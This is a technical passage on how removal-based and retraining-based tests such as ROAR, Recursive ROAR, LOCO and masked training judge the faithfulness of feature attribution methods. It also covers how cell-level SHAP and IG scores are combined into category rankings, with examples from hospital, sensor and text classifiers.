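The choice of replacement token can distort a comparison between models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues replaced removed tokens with mask tokens for BERT and similar networks. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-sequence token instead. A difference in comprehensiveness between BERT and GPT-2 could therefore come partly from the different replacement tokens.

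In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the replacement on four time series datasets. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and removed 2% of the time steps at a time until half were gone. The table gives the average degradation scores for InceptionTime on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from semiconductor manufacturing. "Occlusion" is ablation applied to parts of the series.

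| Replacement in the test | Gradient | IG | SmoothGrad | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Average of the preceding values | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Value with its sign reversed | −0.009 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

Occlusion has by far the best score when the test replaces removed inputs with zeros and by far the worst when it replaces them with noise, even though the model, records and explanations are the same in both rows. Researchers would recommend occlusion if they reported only the first row and GradientSHAP if they reported only the last.

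The values that replace removed inputs in the test can also determine which version of SHAP looks better. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) computed SHAP values for four classifiers on five datasets, using either zeros or the average training series as the baseline. The scores varied little for most combinations of dataset and classifier. The exceptions included MiniRocket, a classifier that feeds the outputs of many convolutional filters to a linear model.

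For MiniRocket on recordings of a weightlifting exercise, the zero baseline scored better when the test replaced values with the overall average, but the average baseline scored better when the test used the local average. Two established tests also gave different results on GunPoint, a set of hand movements. The average baseline scored better on the test that takes its replacement values from the average series of an opposing class and ranks inputs by absolute score. The zero baseline scored better on the test that uses random or average values and ignores inputs with negative scores. The difference may therefore come from how the tests treat the sign of a score as well as from the replacement values.

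### Effects of the class

A fixed replacement can also favour one class. If a test sets every value to zero, every record becomes the same flat series, and the model has to assign that series to some class. Records that the model already placed in this class may lose little predicted probability, even if the explanation is perfect.

Baer and colleagues found strong differences between classes. To make them visible, they subtracted half the gap between the two classes' scores from the average score:

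$$\text{DS}_c=\overline{\text{DS}}-\tfrac12\,\bigl|\overline{\text{DS}}_1-\overline{\text{DS}}_0\bigr|.$$

When the two classes have equal numbers of records, as in the experiments by Baer and colleagues, the adjusted score is the lower of the two classes' scores. On FordA, a set of engine sensor recordings, when the test replaced inputs with zeros, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 for InceptionTime and an adjusted score of −0.001. Its scores were therefore about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues attribute these differences to the classifier, which may have learned to associate certain replacement values with one class.

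Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up with synthetic data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checking whether removal scores agree with the known locations of the informative time steps. Each series contained noise and one pattern: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The pattern was either twice as high or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0, depending on the dataset, which gave eight datasets in total. The team used gradients, IG and occlusion to explain the predictions of ResNet and InceptionTime on these datasets.

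The explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by how well they located the pattern, but better for class 0 in six when judged by removal. Spearman's rho between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so an explanation that located the pattern well was hardly more likely to do well in the removal test.

The scores also depend on the network, which these averages do not show. In the dataset with trends of different heights, when zeros replaced the removed inputs, IG's removal scores were 0.45 for class 0 and 0.05 for class 1 on ResNet, but −0.01 and 0.72 on InceptionTime.

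The location score is also imperfect, because it rewards explanations that cover the whole pattern, while a network may recognise a raised level from just the jump at its start. The low correlation shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one better measures faithfulness.

### GRAIL under two kinds of removal

Menadjiev and colleagues tested GRAIL, their region-based method, under two kinds of removal. GRAIL computes Shapley-type scores and fills in each absent region with a plausible replacement generated by a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves. One version of the test also replaces regions this way, while the other uses cruder replacements. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the regions' attributions and the changes in output when the test removes each region.

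| Method | Synthetic: generated | Synthetic: spliced | ECG: generated | ECG: spliced | FordA: generated | FordA: spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| IG | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |

On the synthetic data, GRAIL has a positive score with generated replacements and a negative score with spliced ones, while all twelve competing methods show the reverse. On all six datasets, either GRAIL or its variant that finds its own regions ranks first with generated replacements, but neither ranks first on any of them with spliced ones.

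Menadjiev and colleagues describe the reversal on synthetic data as "teaching-to-the-test" and report both scores for that reason. They also write that the disagreement disappears on electrocardiograms, which overstates GRAIL's performance. Its score there is positive under both kinds of removal, but eight of the twelve competing methods score higher when the test uses spliced replacements.

The generated replacements may not be realistic enough to settle the matter. The Gaussian process fitted the synthetic data worse than it fitted the electrocardiograms, yet GRAIL's advantage was largest on the synthetic data. The synthetic background is independent noise from one time step to the next, which a smooth curve describes poorly. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate on both kinds of data.

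Different generators also produce different explanations and different scores, so "realistic resampling" is not a single neutral standard. In a smaller synthetic experiment, GRAIL scored 0.66 with generated replacements and −0.09 with spliced ones. When a conditional variational autoencoder supplied GRAIL's replacements instead, the scores were 0.61 and 0.34. With a diffusion model they were 0.43 and 0.44, although that run used far fewer samples.

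### Why removal scores cannot judge ablation

GRAIL's faithfulness score compares each region's attribution with the effect of removing that region, so it measures how closely a method agrees with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out with the same replacement would score a perfect 1, apart from sampling noise.

Cumulative removal has a similar bias. *Normalized AOPC* finds the highest possible comprehensiveness for a record by searching through orders of removal and keeping those that lower the output most. The best order found, if presented as an explanation, would score at least as high on comprehensiveness as SHAP, IG or attention, because the search uses the same ablations as the test.

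A removal test is therefore not a neutral way to choose between leave-one-out and SHAP, and its result may depend on how many inputs it removes. For example, the earlier model with two redundant inputs outputs 0.6 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and adds 0.2 for $x_3$. Leave-one-out ranks $x_3$ first, while SHAP ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above it.

| Inputs removed | Drop in leave-one-out's order | Drop in SHAP's order |
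|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Leave-one-out wins if the test removes one input, and SHAP wins if it removes two or averages over all three steps.

However, using the same kind of replacement in training and testing doesn't guarantee a good score, because an approximation can be too poor to benefit from the match. Menadjiev and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate GRAIL's scores quickly, first with spliced replacements and then with generated ones. When they tested it with generated replacements, its faithfulness on synthetic data was −0.18 after training with spliced replacements and −0.20 after training with generated ones.

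Removal scores are still useful for finding out how a model behaves when an input is missing. For example, an engineer can find out which sensor failures would change an alarm by replacing sensor readings with values that resemble a failed sensor's output. The bias becomes a problem when researchers use the same scores as a general measure of faithfulness.

### Accuracy and predicted probability

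Ablation measured by accuracy and attributions of a predicted score can rank inputs differently without either being wrong.

Suppose a two-class model correctly classifies 100 patients. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for 80 of them and 0.52 for the other 20. Removing lactate lowers the first group's probability to 0.65 and does not affect the second. Removing temperature lowers the second group's probability to 0.47 and does not affect the first.

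| Input removed | Average drop in probability | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.24 | 0 points |
| Temperature | 0.01 | 20 points |

Lactate accounts for much of the model's confidence, but temperature determines the predicted class in close cases, so lactate should rank first in an explanation of the probabilities and temperature first in an accuracy test.

Accuracy can be a poor measure of an input's importance when one class is rare. Fan and colleagues' transformer for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, had an accuracy of 0.997 but an F1 score of 0.09. Nearly all of its correct predictions were for patients without the complication, so removing an input could destroy what little ability it had to detect the condition while hardly changing its accuracy.

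Accuracy can recover as more of a series is replaced. Papadeas and colleagues tested MiniRocket on GunPoint by ranking values with SHAP, using the average series as the SHAP baseline, and replacing them in that order. Accuracy fell slightly and then rose again, while the predicted class's probability hardly changed. Studies should therefore state which quantity they measured and use the same one when comparing ablation with attributions.

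### Remedies and their limits

Removing inputs together is the most direct way to deal with redundancy and self-repair. For two inputs, this means comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops. In Edin and colleagues' model that needs only one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the separate drops are zero and the joint drop is 0.7, which reveals the redundancy. In the model that needs both, each separate drop is 0.7, and so is the joint drop.

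The number of pairs grows quickly, from 105 in the fifteen-cell hospital record to 28,680 in a record with 240 inputs. Testing pairs also misses information that three inputs share, because the third input still contains it when the other two are removed. Removing larger groups solves this only if the researcher knows which inputs belong together, and removing more inputs makes the record less realistic.

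Removing inputs together also measures something different from removing them one at a time. Edin and colleagues use the philosopher Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, because the other's shot is also fatal. Removing one sensor tests whether a prediction survives that sensor's failure, while testing whether the model relies on information that several sensors share requires removing them together. GIM approximates the joint effect without extra removals, but it assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive.

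Repeating the test with several replacements shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them. Baer and colleagues recommend using replacements that push the prediction towards different classes and reporting results separately for each class. Agreement among zeros, averages and noise is better evidence than a result from one replacement, although all three can create the same abrupt edges. Reporting the results for each replacement separately is more informative than averaging them, because a strongly positive and a strongly negative score can average to what looks like a weak but harmless result.

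A random control should remove as many inputs as the explanation does, in a similar arrangement. Removing thirty consecutive time steps leaves one gap, while removing thirty scattered steps can create many small jumps, so randomly chosen single steps are a poor control for a continuous segment. Segment length also affects removal tests. Papadeas and colleagues improved SHAP's results in these tests by dividing each segment's score by its length before assigning it to the time steps, especially when the segments were very uneven.

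Even a well-matched random control is biased if the explanation favours unusual values. IG's scores grow with an input's distance from the baseline, so its top inputs are often far from the baseline. Replacing them with that baseline changes the record more than replacing random inputs does, and some of the additional drop may come from the size of the change.

Normalised scores make results more comparable across models. Edin and colleagues find the lowest and highest average drops that any order can produce for the model and record, then compute

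$$D_{\text{norm}}(r)=\frac{D(r)-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}.$$

After the correction, the correct rankings for both linear models have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The correction can be large. On the same dataset, the highest possible drop averaged 0.3 for one trained model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

Finding the exact limits requires searching every order of removal, and twelve inputs have 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues also use beam search, which builds orders one input at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News required 1,000. For a single record and model, normalisation doesn't change which method scores higher, though it can change the averages over many records. Normalisation measures success against the best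 order under the chosen replacement, so it doesn't correct for an unrealistic replacement or the bias towards ablation.

Another approach is to train the model on data that includes similar replacements. The original version of InterpretTime, one of the tests that Papadeas and colleagues used, requires developers to add noise to the training data for this reason. Papadeas and colleagues skipped this step because it lowered the accuracy of classifiers other than neural networks, and they suspect that this made their results less consistent. Adding the noise would also have meant testing retrained classifiers instead of the original ones.

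## Training the model again without the inputs

Removing inputs may lower the accuracy of a classifier trained only on sequences without gaps, even when those inputs hardly matter, because the classifier was not trained to handle gaps. To separate this effect from the loss of useful information, researchers also remove the inputs from the training data, train a new model on what remains and measure its accuracy.

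Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A network trained on intact photographs was 76.68% accurate on intact ones but only 0.5% accurate on the altered ones. Networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53% on them, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such photographs.

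### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues built a test of explanation methods on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and use the explanation method to score every input in every training and test example.
2. In each example, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the inputs with an uninformative value, such as the average.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
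4. Repeat the training with other random seeds, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for larger fractions, up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen inputs and compare the two accuracy curves.

If accuracy falls faster than it does when inputs are removed at random, the method has found informative inputs. If not, either the method has failed or other inputs carry the same information.

On three image datasets, with five networks trained at each level of removal, removing the pixels that gradients or IG ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure for DeepSHAP and IG on small images, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Neighbouring pixels nearly duplicate each other, so when a method scatters its top scores,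 the remaining pixels still give the new network much of the same information.

### Recursive ROAR

Text is redundant too. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may highlight only "great", and a model retrained without that word can learn to use "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore mask the 10% of tokens ranked most important, retrain, recompute the explanation for the new model, then repeat with another 10% until every token is masked. If the explanation method works, it should rank "liked" highest once "great" is masked.

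They tested a BiLSTM with one attention layer, the design from Jain and Wallace's experiments, and RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The eight datasets cover sentiment, diagnoses in hospital records, sentence pairs and three synthetic question-answering tasks. The score compares the performance $p(r)$ after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens in ranked order with the performance $b(r)$ after masking the same fraction at random:

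$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\int_0^1\,[\,b(r)-p(r)\,]\,dr}{\int_0^1\,[\,b(r)-b(1)\,]\,dr}.$$

A score of 0% is no better than random. A score of 100% means performance immediately drops to the level reached with every token masked. The table gives averages over five seeds, in percent.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: IG | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
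| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every dataset and model. IG does worse than random on SNLI with the BiLSTM but best with RoBERTa. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Attention has the highest average of the three methods on six of the eight datasets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, which they say contradicts much earlier work.

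The conflict is smaller than it looks. A ranking scores well on Recursive ROAR if it finds words that are informative about the class. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network, a high score does not show how the LSTM used those words.

The table has no column for RoBERTa's attention because there is no single way to turn its many heads into one score per token. SHAP is missing because it is too slow. Fan and colleagues report eight seconds per prediction for KernelSHAP. At that speed, explaining the 25,878 IMDB reviews once would take about 58 hours, and nine rounds with five seeds would take more than 100 days.

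### What the new model can and cannot reveal

Statisticians use a simpler version of the test called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. They fit one model with all the inputs and another without a given input or category, then compare the errors. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the LOCO importance of input $j$ as

$$\psi_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr],$$

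where $Y$ is the outcome, $\mu$ its expected value given all the inputs, and $\mu_{-j}$ its expected value given all except $j$. The formula contains no trained network. It measures how much worse the best possible prediction becomes without the input, whereas SHAP, IG and ablation of a trained model describe that model.

Suppose a hospital's records contain the same laboratory results twice, as categories A and B, and the trained network uses only A. Its accuracy is 85%, and the best accuracy possible without any laboratory results is 75%. For simplicity, assume that masking a category lowers accuracy only by removing its information.

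| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, inputs masked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| New network, trained without them | 0 | 0 | 10 |

SHAP with a fixed baseline and IG would both give all the credit to A, in agreement with the first row. Retraining without A doesn't reduce performance because the new network learns to use B. If a different random seed had produced an original network that used only B, only the first row would change. A zero after retraining therefore means that the hospital could build an equally good model without A, but switching off A in the current model would still lower performance by ten points.

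Recomputing the explanations after retraining does not change this. Recursive ROAR would remove input A, retrain the network, and then remove input B if the new explanations showed that the network now relied on it. This scores the explanation method more fairly, but the second round's explanations describe a different network from the original.

A model can also use inputs whose removal does not lower accuracy after retraining. In an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, four of 16 inputs carry information about the class, but all 16 share a source of noise. A linear model fitted to such data generally puts weight on the other twelve because they help it subtract the noise from the informative four. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative inputs. They attribute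 the first result to a flaw in testing without retraining, but the original model did depend on the twelve inputs, and the retrained model cancelled the noise in another way.

Partial redundancy has a milder effect. In a linear model with standardised inputs, an input's LOCO importance is its squared coefficient times the share of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. A correlation of 0.9 with one other input therefore leaves 19% of the squared coefficient. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated ten inputs, two of them correlated at 0.9. Shuffling either of these in a trained random forest or neural network made it look more important than three independent inputs with the same true coefficient. Retraining after removing or shuffling either one made it look less important. They recommend removing correlated inputs together before retraining.

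The opposite experiment, training on one input alone, gives each duplicate full credit. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) calls this measure keep-one-in. In the hospital example, A and B would each score as highly alone as they do together, so a high keep-one-in score with a LOCO score of zero suggests redundancy. Shapley values computed over retrained models divide the credit among duplicates, but Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that these values, like conditional Shapley values, can give credit to an input whose coefficient is zero.

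### Clues in the pattern of gaps

Removing different inputs from each example can give the new model a clue about the class. If an explanation leads researchers to mask "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. Accuracy may then stay high or rise, so that a good explanation gets a poor score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image, where the position of the gap reveals the answer even after the object is masked.

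ROAR scores can also be too favourable. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet one form of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. This is probably because the test then removes whole regions, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 0.71 after removing half the pixels at random and 0.28 after removing a randomly placed rectangle of the same area. These experiments used only images, but a continuous stretch of a sensor trace may be similarly hard to reconstruct.

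### How many training runs

Two networks trained on identical data with different seeds differ slightly in accuracy, and the effect of a removal has to stand out from that variation. If performance has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

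runs with the input and as many without it. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

The 95% intervals that Madsen and colleagues report for their unmasked BiLSTMs imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 F1 points on SST and 2.9 on Diabetes. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 13 runs per condition on SST and more than 130 on Diabetes. Five runs, the number both ROAR studies used, are enough to reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations, or nearly six points on Diabetes. These figures are rough because five runs also give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. More runs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set.

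Some of the rankings in the Recursive ROAR table are therefore uncertain. On Anemia, the interval for BiLSTM attention (0.8 to 15.5) overlaps the one for gradients (−3.1 to 3.8). Madsen and colleagues also state that their scores evaluate a model architecture, because each round trains new networks. Averaging over more seeds makes that evaluation more precise but gives no further information about the particular network a hospital uses.

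### Training once with random gaps

The alternative is to include masked text in the original fine-tuning. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They can then mask any combination of tokens in the input without retraining the model.

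Across 16 datasets, masked training did not reduce average performance on intact texts, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. With every token masked, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the mask-trained models did roughly as well as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The two were consistently similar only with masked training, which kept them similar even when an explanation was used to choose the tokens to mask.

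The next table compares their scores with those from Recursive ROAR. Both procedures recompute the explanation after each removal and report RACU in percent.

| Ranking | SST: masked training | SST: Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2: masked training | bAbI-2: Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| IG, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
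| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |

Signed rankings can exceed 100% because removing tokens in their order takes out the evidence for the correct class first, which pushes the model towards the wrong one. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because both mask tokens. The higher scores for gradients and IG may mean that masked training makes a model easier to explain. The comparison with Recursive ROAR does not establish this, because Recursive ROAR measures different networks and can leak the class.

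Masked training gives developers one model that they can both deploy and test, including on single records. For a classifier already in use, however, it produces a replacement. In the hospital example, the original network used only A. Masked training would hide A in some records while leaving B visible, so the new network would learn to use B when A is missing. Masking A alone would then reduce the new network's accuracy little or not at all, which would not be true of the original.

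Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accepted this limitation and fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on inputs with random gaps. They used this copy only for testing explanations, with the same copy for every explanation method, and never removed more inputs in the test than in the fine-tuning. To check the procedure, they added increasing amounts of noise to IG explanations, so that the correct order of quality was known. For an LSTM that detects boiler faults, they kept the top-ranked inputs and removed others. The rank correlation between the resulting order and the correct one was 0.86 for F-Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for removal without retraining. On a second set of sensor data, all three recovered the overall order perfectly. The check shows that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than deciding between IG and SHAP.

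*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of a set of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on the altered states that those interventions create. If the interventions mask text, the model must have seen masked text in training. A developer can easily arrange this when training a new classifier, but an auditor explaining an existing one usually cannot, and can only report how that model responds to a particular replacement for the masked text.

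## Ranking categories instead of single inputs

For two days of hourly readings on 40 laboratory tests, an attribution method produces 1,920 scores, most of them too small to interpret individually. People who use a model often want to compare whole categories of input instead. A hospital deciding which data feeds to maintain wants to know whether the predictions depend mainly on vital signs, laboratory tests or medications, and an engineer wants to know which sensor matters most. Both need one number per category, and changing the rule for combining individual scores into that number can reverse the ranking even when the attribution method stays the same.

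### From cell scores to category scores

Let $\phi_i$ be the SHAP or IG score of cell $i$, and let $g$ be the set of cells in a category. Common rules are

$$\text{signed sum}=\sum_{i\in g}\phi_i,\qquad \text{absolute sum}=\sum_{i\in g}|\phi_i|,\qquad \text{mean per input}=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}|\phi_i|.$$

Suppose a record has two laboratory results, with scores of +0.5 and −0.4, and one vital sign, with a score of +0.3.

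| Rule | Laboratory tests | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Absolute sum | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean per input | 0.45 | 0.3 |

The signed sum is the category's net effect. With SHAP or IG, the signed sums of all categories add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. But opposing scores cancel, so laboratory tests look unimportant here even though one result raised the risk a lot and the other lowered it almost as much. The absolute sum counts both effects, but the category totals then don't add up to the difference from the baseline output.

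Absolute sums also favour large categories. Suppose each of the 1,920 laboratory cells randomly scores +0.001 or −0.001, while a single medication scores +0.3. The absolute sum is 1.92 for the laboratory tests and 0.3 for the medication. The signed sum for the laboratory tests would typically be only about 0.04 in either direction. Random estimation error inflates absolute sums in the same way. Dividing by the number of cells removes this advantage but creates the opposite bias. If one laboratory result scored 0.3 and the other 1,919 scored zero, the category's mean would be only 0.00016.

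A ranking for the whole model also needs an average over records, and the order of the steps matters. If laboratory tests add 0.3 to the risk of half the patients and subtract 0.3 from that of the other half, their average signed sum is zero. To measure influence in either direction, one can add up the signed scores within each record, take the absolute value of the total, and only then average over the $n$ records:

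$$I_g=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in g}\phi_i^{(r)}\Bigr|.$$

This gives laboratory tests a score of 0.3. The score also depends on which records are averaged. A drug that adds 0.3 to the risk of the 5% of patients who take it scores 0.015 over all patients but 0.3 over those who take it. Averaging over cells instead of patients gives long hospital stays more weight.

### Scoring a category as one unit

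*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) describes two simple ways to value a group: add up its members' scores, or merge the members into a single player and score that player. Merging requires new runs of the model because the merged player's score can't be calculated from the members' separate scores.

Group ablation removes all of a category's cells at once. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect on accuracy by shuffling the category's values jointly. If the category is laboratory results, each patient receives another patient's complete set, which preserves the relationships among the tests.

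Group Shapley values use the ordinary Shapley formula but switch whole categories on and off instead of single inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) point out in *groupShapley* that this greatly reduces computation. Replacing 50 inputs with five groups cuts the number of subsets by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. In a record with 240 cells from five measurements, treating each measurement as a group leaves 32 subsets. With a single baseline, 32 model runs give the exact values, without the sampling error that KernelSHAP has on single cells.

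Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, define group versions of both Shapley values and IG to explain why a model's predictions differ between two sets of data. Their group IG moves all inputs from baseline to record along a straight line, as ordinary IG does. For a single record, let a switch $t_g$ move a whole category from its baseline values at 0 to its recorded values at 1. On the straight line all switches have the same value $\alpha$, and the chain rule gives

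$$\text{IG}_g=\int_0^1\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_{i\in g}\text{IG}_i.$$

Group IG is always the signed sum of the ordinary IG scores. Group Shapley values can differ from the sum of single Shapley values. They differ, for example, for the function $f=x_1x_2x_3$ when category A contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, category B contains $x_3$, every input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

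| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group IG | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Group ablation | 1 | 1 |

Each single input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so category A's two inputs get 2/3 in total and category B's one input gets 1/3. When the categories are the players, each gets 1/2, because the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second category is added and each category comes second in half of the orders. Ablation also ranks the categories equally, since removing either one takes the output to zero.

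IG and baseline Shapley give each input the same attribution on this function, as they do on every multilinear function, but their group versions give the categories different scores. If the model also adds $0.2x_3$, group IG and summed Shapley values rank A first, by 0.67 to 0.53, while group Shapley values rank B first, by 0.7 to 0.5.

Au and colleagues trace the difference between summed and group Shapley values to interactions among three or more inputs from more than one category. Main effects, interactions within one category and interactions between two inputs contribute equally to both. If an interaction involves $k$ inputs from $c$ categories, and $a_g$ of those inputs belong to category $g$, the category's share of the interaction is $a_g/k$ under summed Shapley values and $1/c$ under group Shapley values.

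Jullum and colleagues fill in absent inputs with conditional expectations, so correlation between categories can also cause a gap. They prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per category, and the categories are independent. In their simulations with ten inputs, stronger correlation between the categories widened the gap even for a linear model.

Their nonlinear model with terms that combine inputs from different groups, such as $x_1x_5^2$, showed a large gap between the two calculations even when all inputs were independent. In theory, the two should agree exactly, because each term involves only two inputs and both calculations split its interaction in half. The gap probably comes from numerical error, since they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws.

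Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed Shapley values, which take longer to compute and are not the Shapley values of a game between categories. But a category's group Shapley value depends on how finely one divides the other categories. Splitting A into two categories lowers B's value from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the model and B are unchanged. A hospital could therefore change the rank of vital signs by listing blood chemistry separately from blood counts. Group values are most useful when the categories are real units, such as data feeds that fail as a whole.

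Owen values provide scores for both levels. They average only over orders in which the members of a category are turned on consecutively. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/4 each and $x_3$ gets 1/2, so the category totals equal the group Shapley values. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that this equality always holds for Owen values but not for ordinary Shapley values.

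### Categories in models with attention

An LSTM with one attention layer assigns each hour one weight, which covers every category recorded in that hour. Suppose a patient record has three hours with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, where vital signs were recorded every hour and laboratory results only in hour 3. Adding up the weights of the hours in which each category appears gives 1.0 for vital signs and 0.7 for laboratory tests. This ranking reflects how often each category was recorded, and it would be the same even if the model ignored vital signs.

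Attention weights can rank categories only if each category has its own tokens. The weights are never negative, so a category's total behaves like a sum of absolute values. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 80 laboratory tokens and 20 medication tokens, the laboratory total is 0.8 and the medication total is 0.2. Dividing each total by the category's share of the tokens gives a fairer comparison. In late layers, a laboratory token may also carry information from a medication.

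Inha, Vali and colleagues (2026), in *T-MoXAI*, built a transformer that predicts the outcome of fertility treatment from a series of clinic visits. Each visit has one token for an ultrasound image and one for a table of clinical data, such as age and hormone levels. They measure a data type's importance at a visit by the attention its token receives from the classification token, averaged over layers and heads. This measure can rank ultrasound against clinical data, but it can't rank age against hormone levels because they share a token.

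T-MoXAI applies all four methods to one task, but mostly at different levels. It scores visits with Shapley values, data types with attention, and entries in the clinical table with IG. Only attention and ablation apply to the same two categories, ultrasound and clinical data. Removing ultrasound lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.660 to 0.601, while removing clinical data lowered it to 0.631, so ultrasound ranks first by ablation. Inha and colleagues do not compare this ranking with the one from attention.

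Such a comparison would have been weak evidence anyway. The ablation scores match those of separately trained models that used only one kind of data, so they measure how useful each kind is for the task more than how the full model uses it. Inha and colleagues also rewarded attention that spread over several tokens during training, which could make the two categories look more equal. Their test set was small too. If it contained 15% of the 1,502 records and had the overall success rate of 23%, the standard error of each area under the curve is roughly 0.045, which is larger than the 0.030 gap between the two ablated models.

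### Agreement between short rankings

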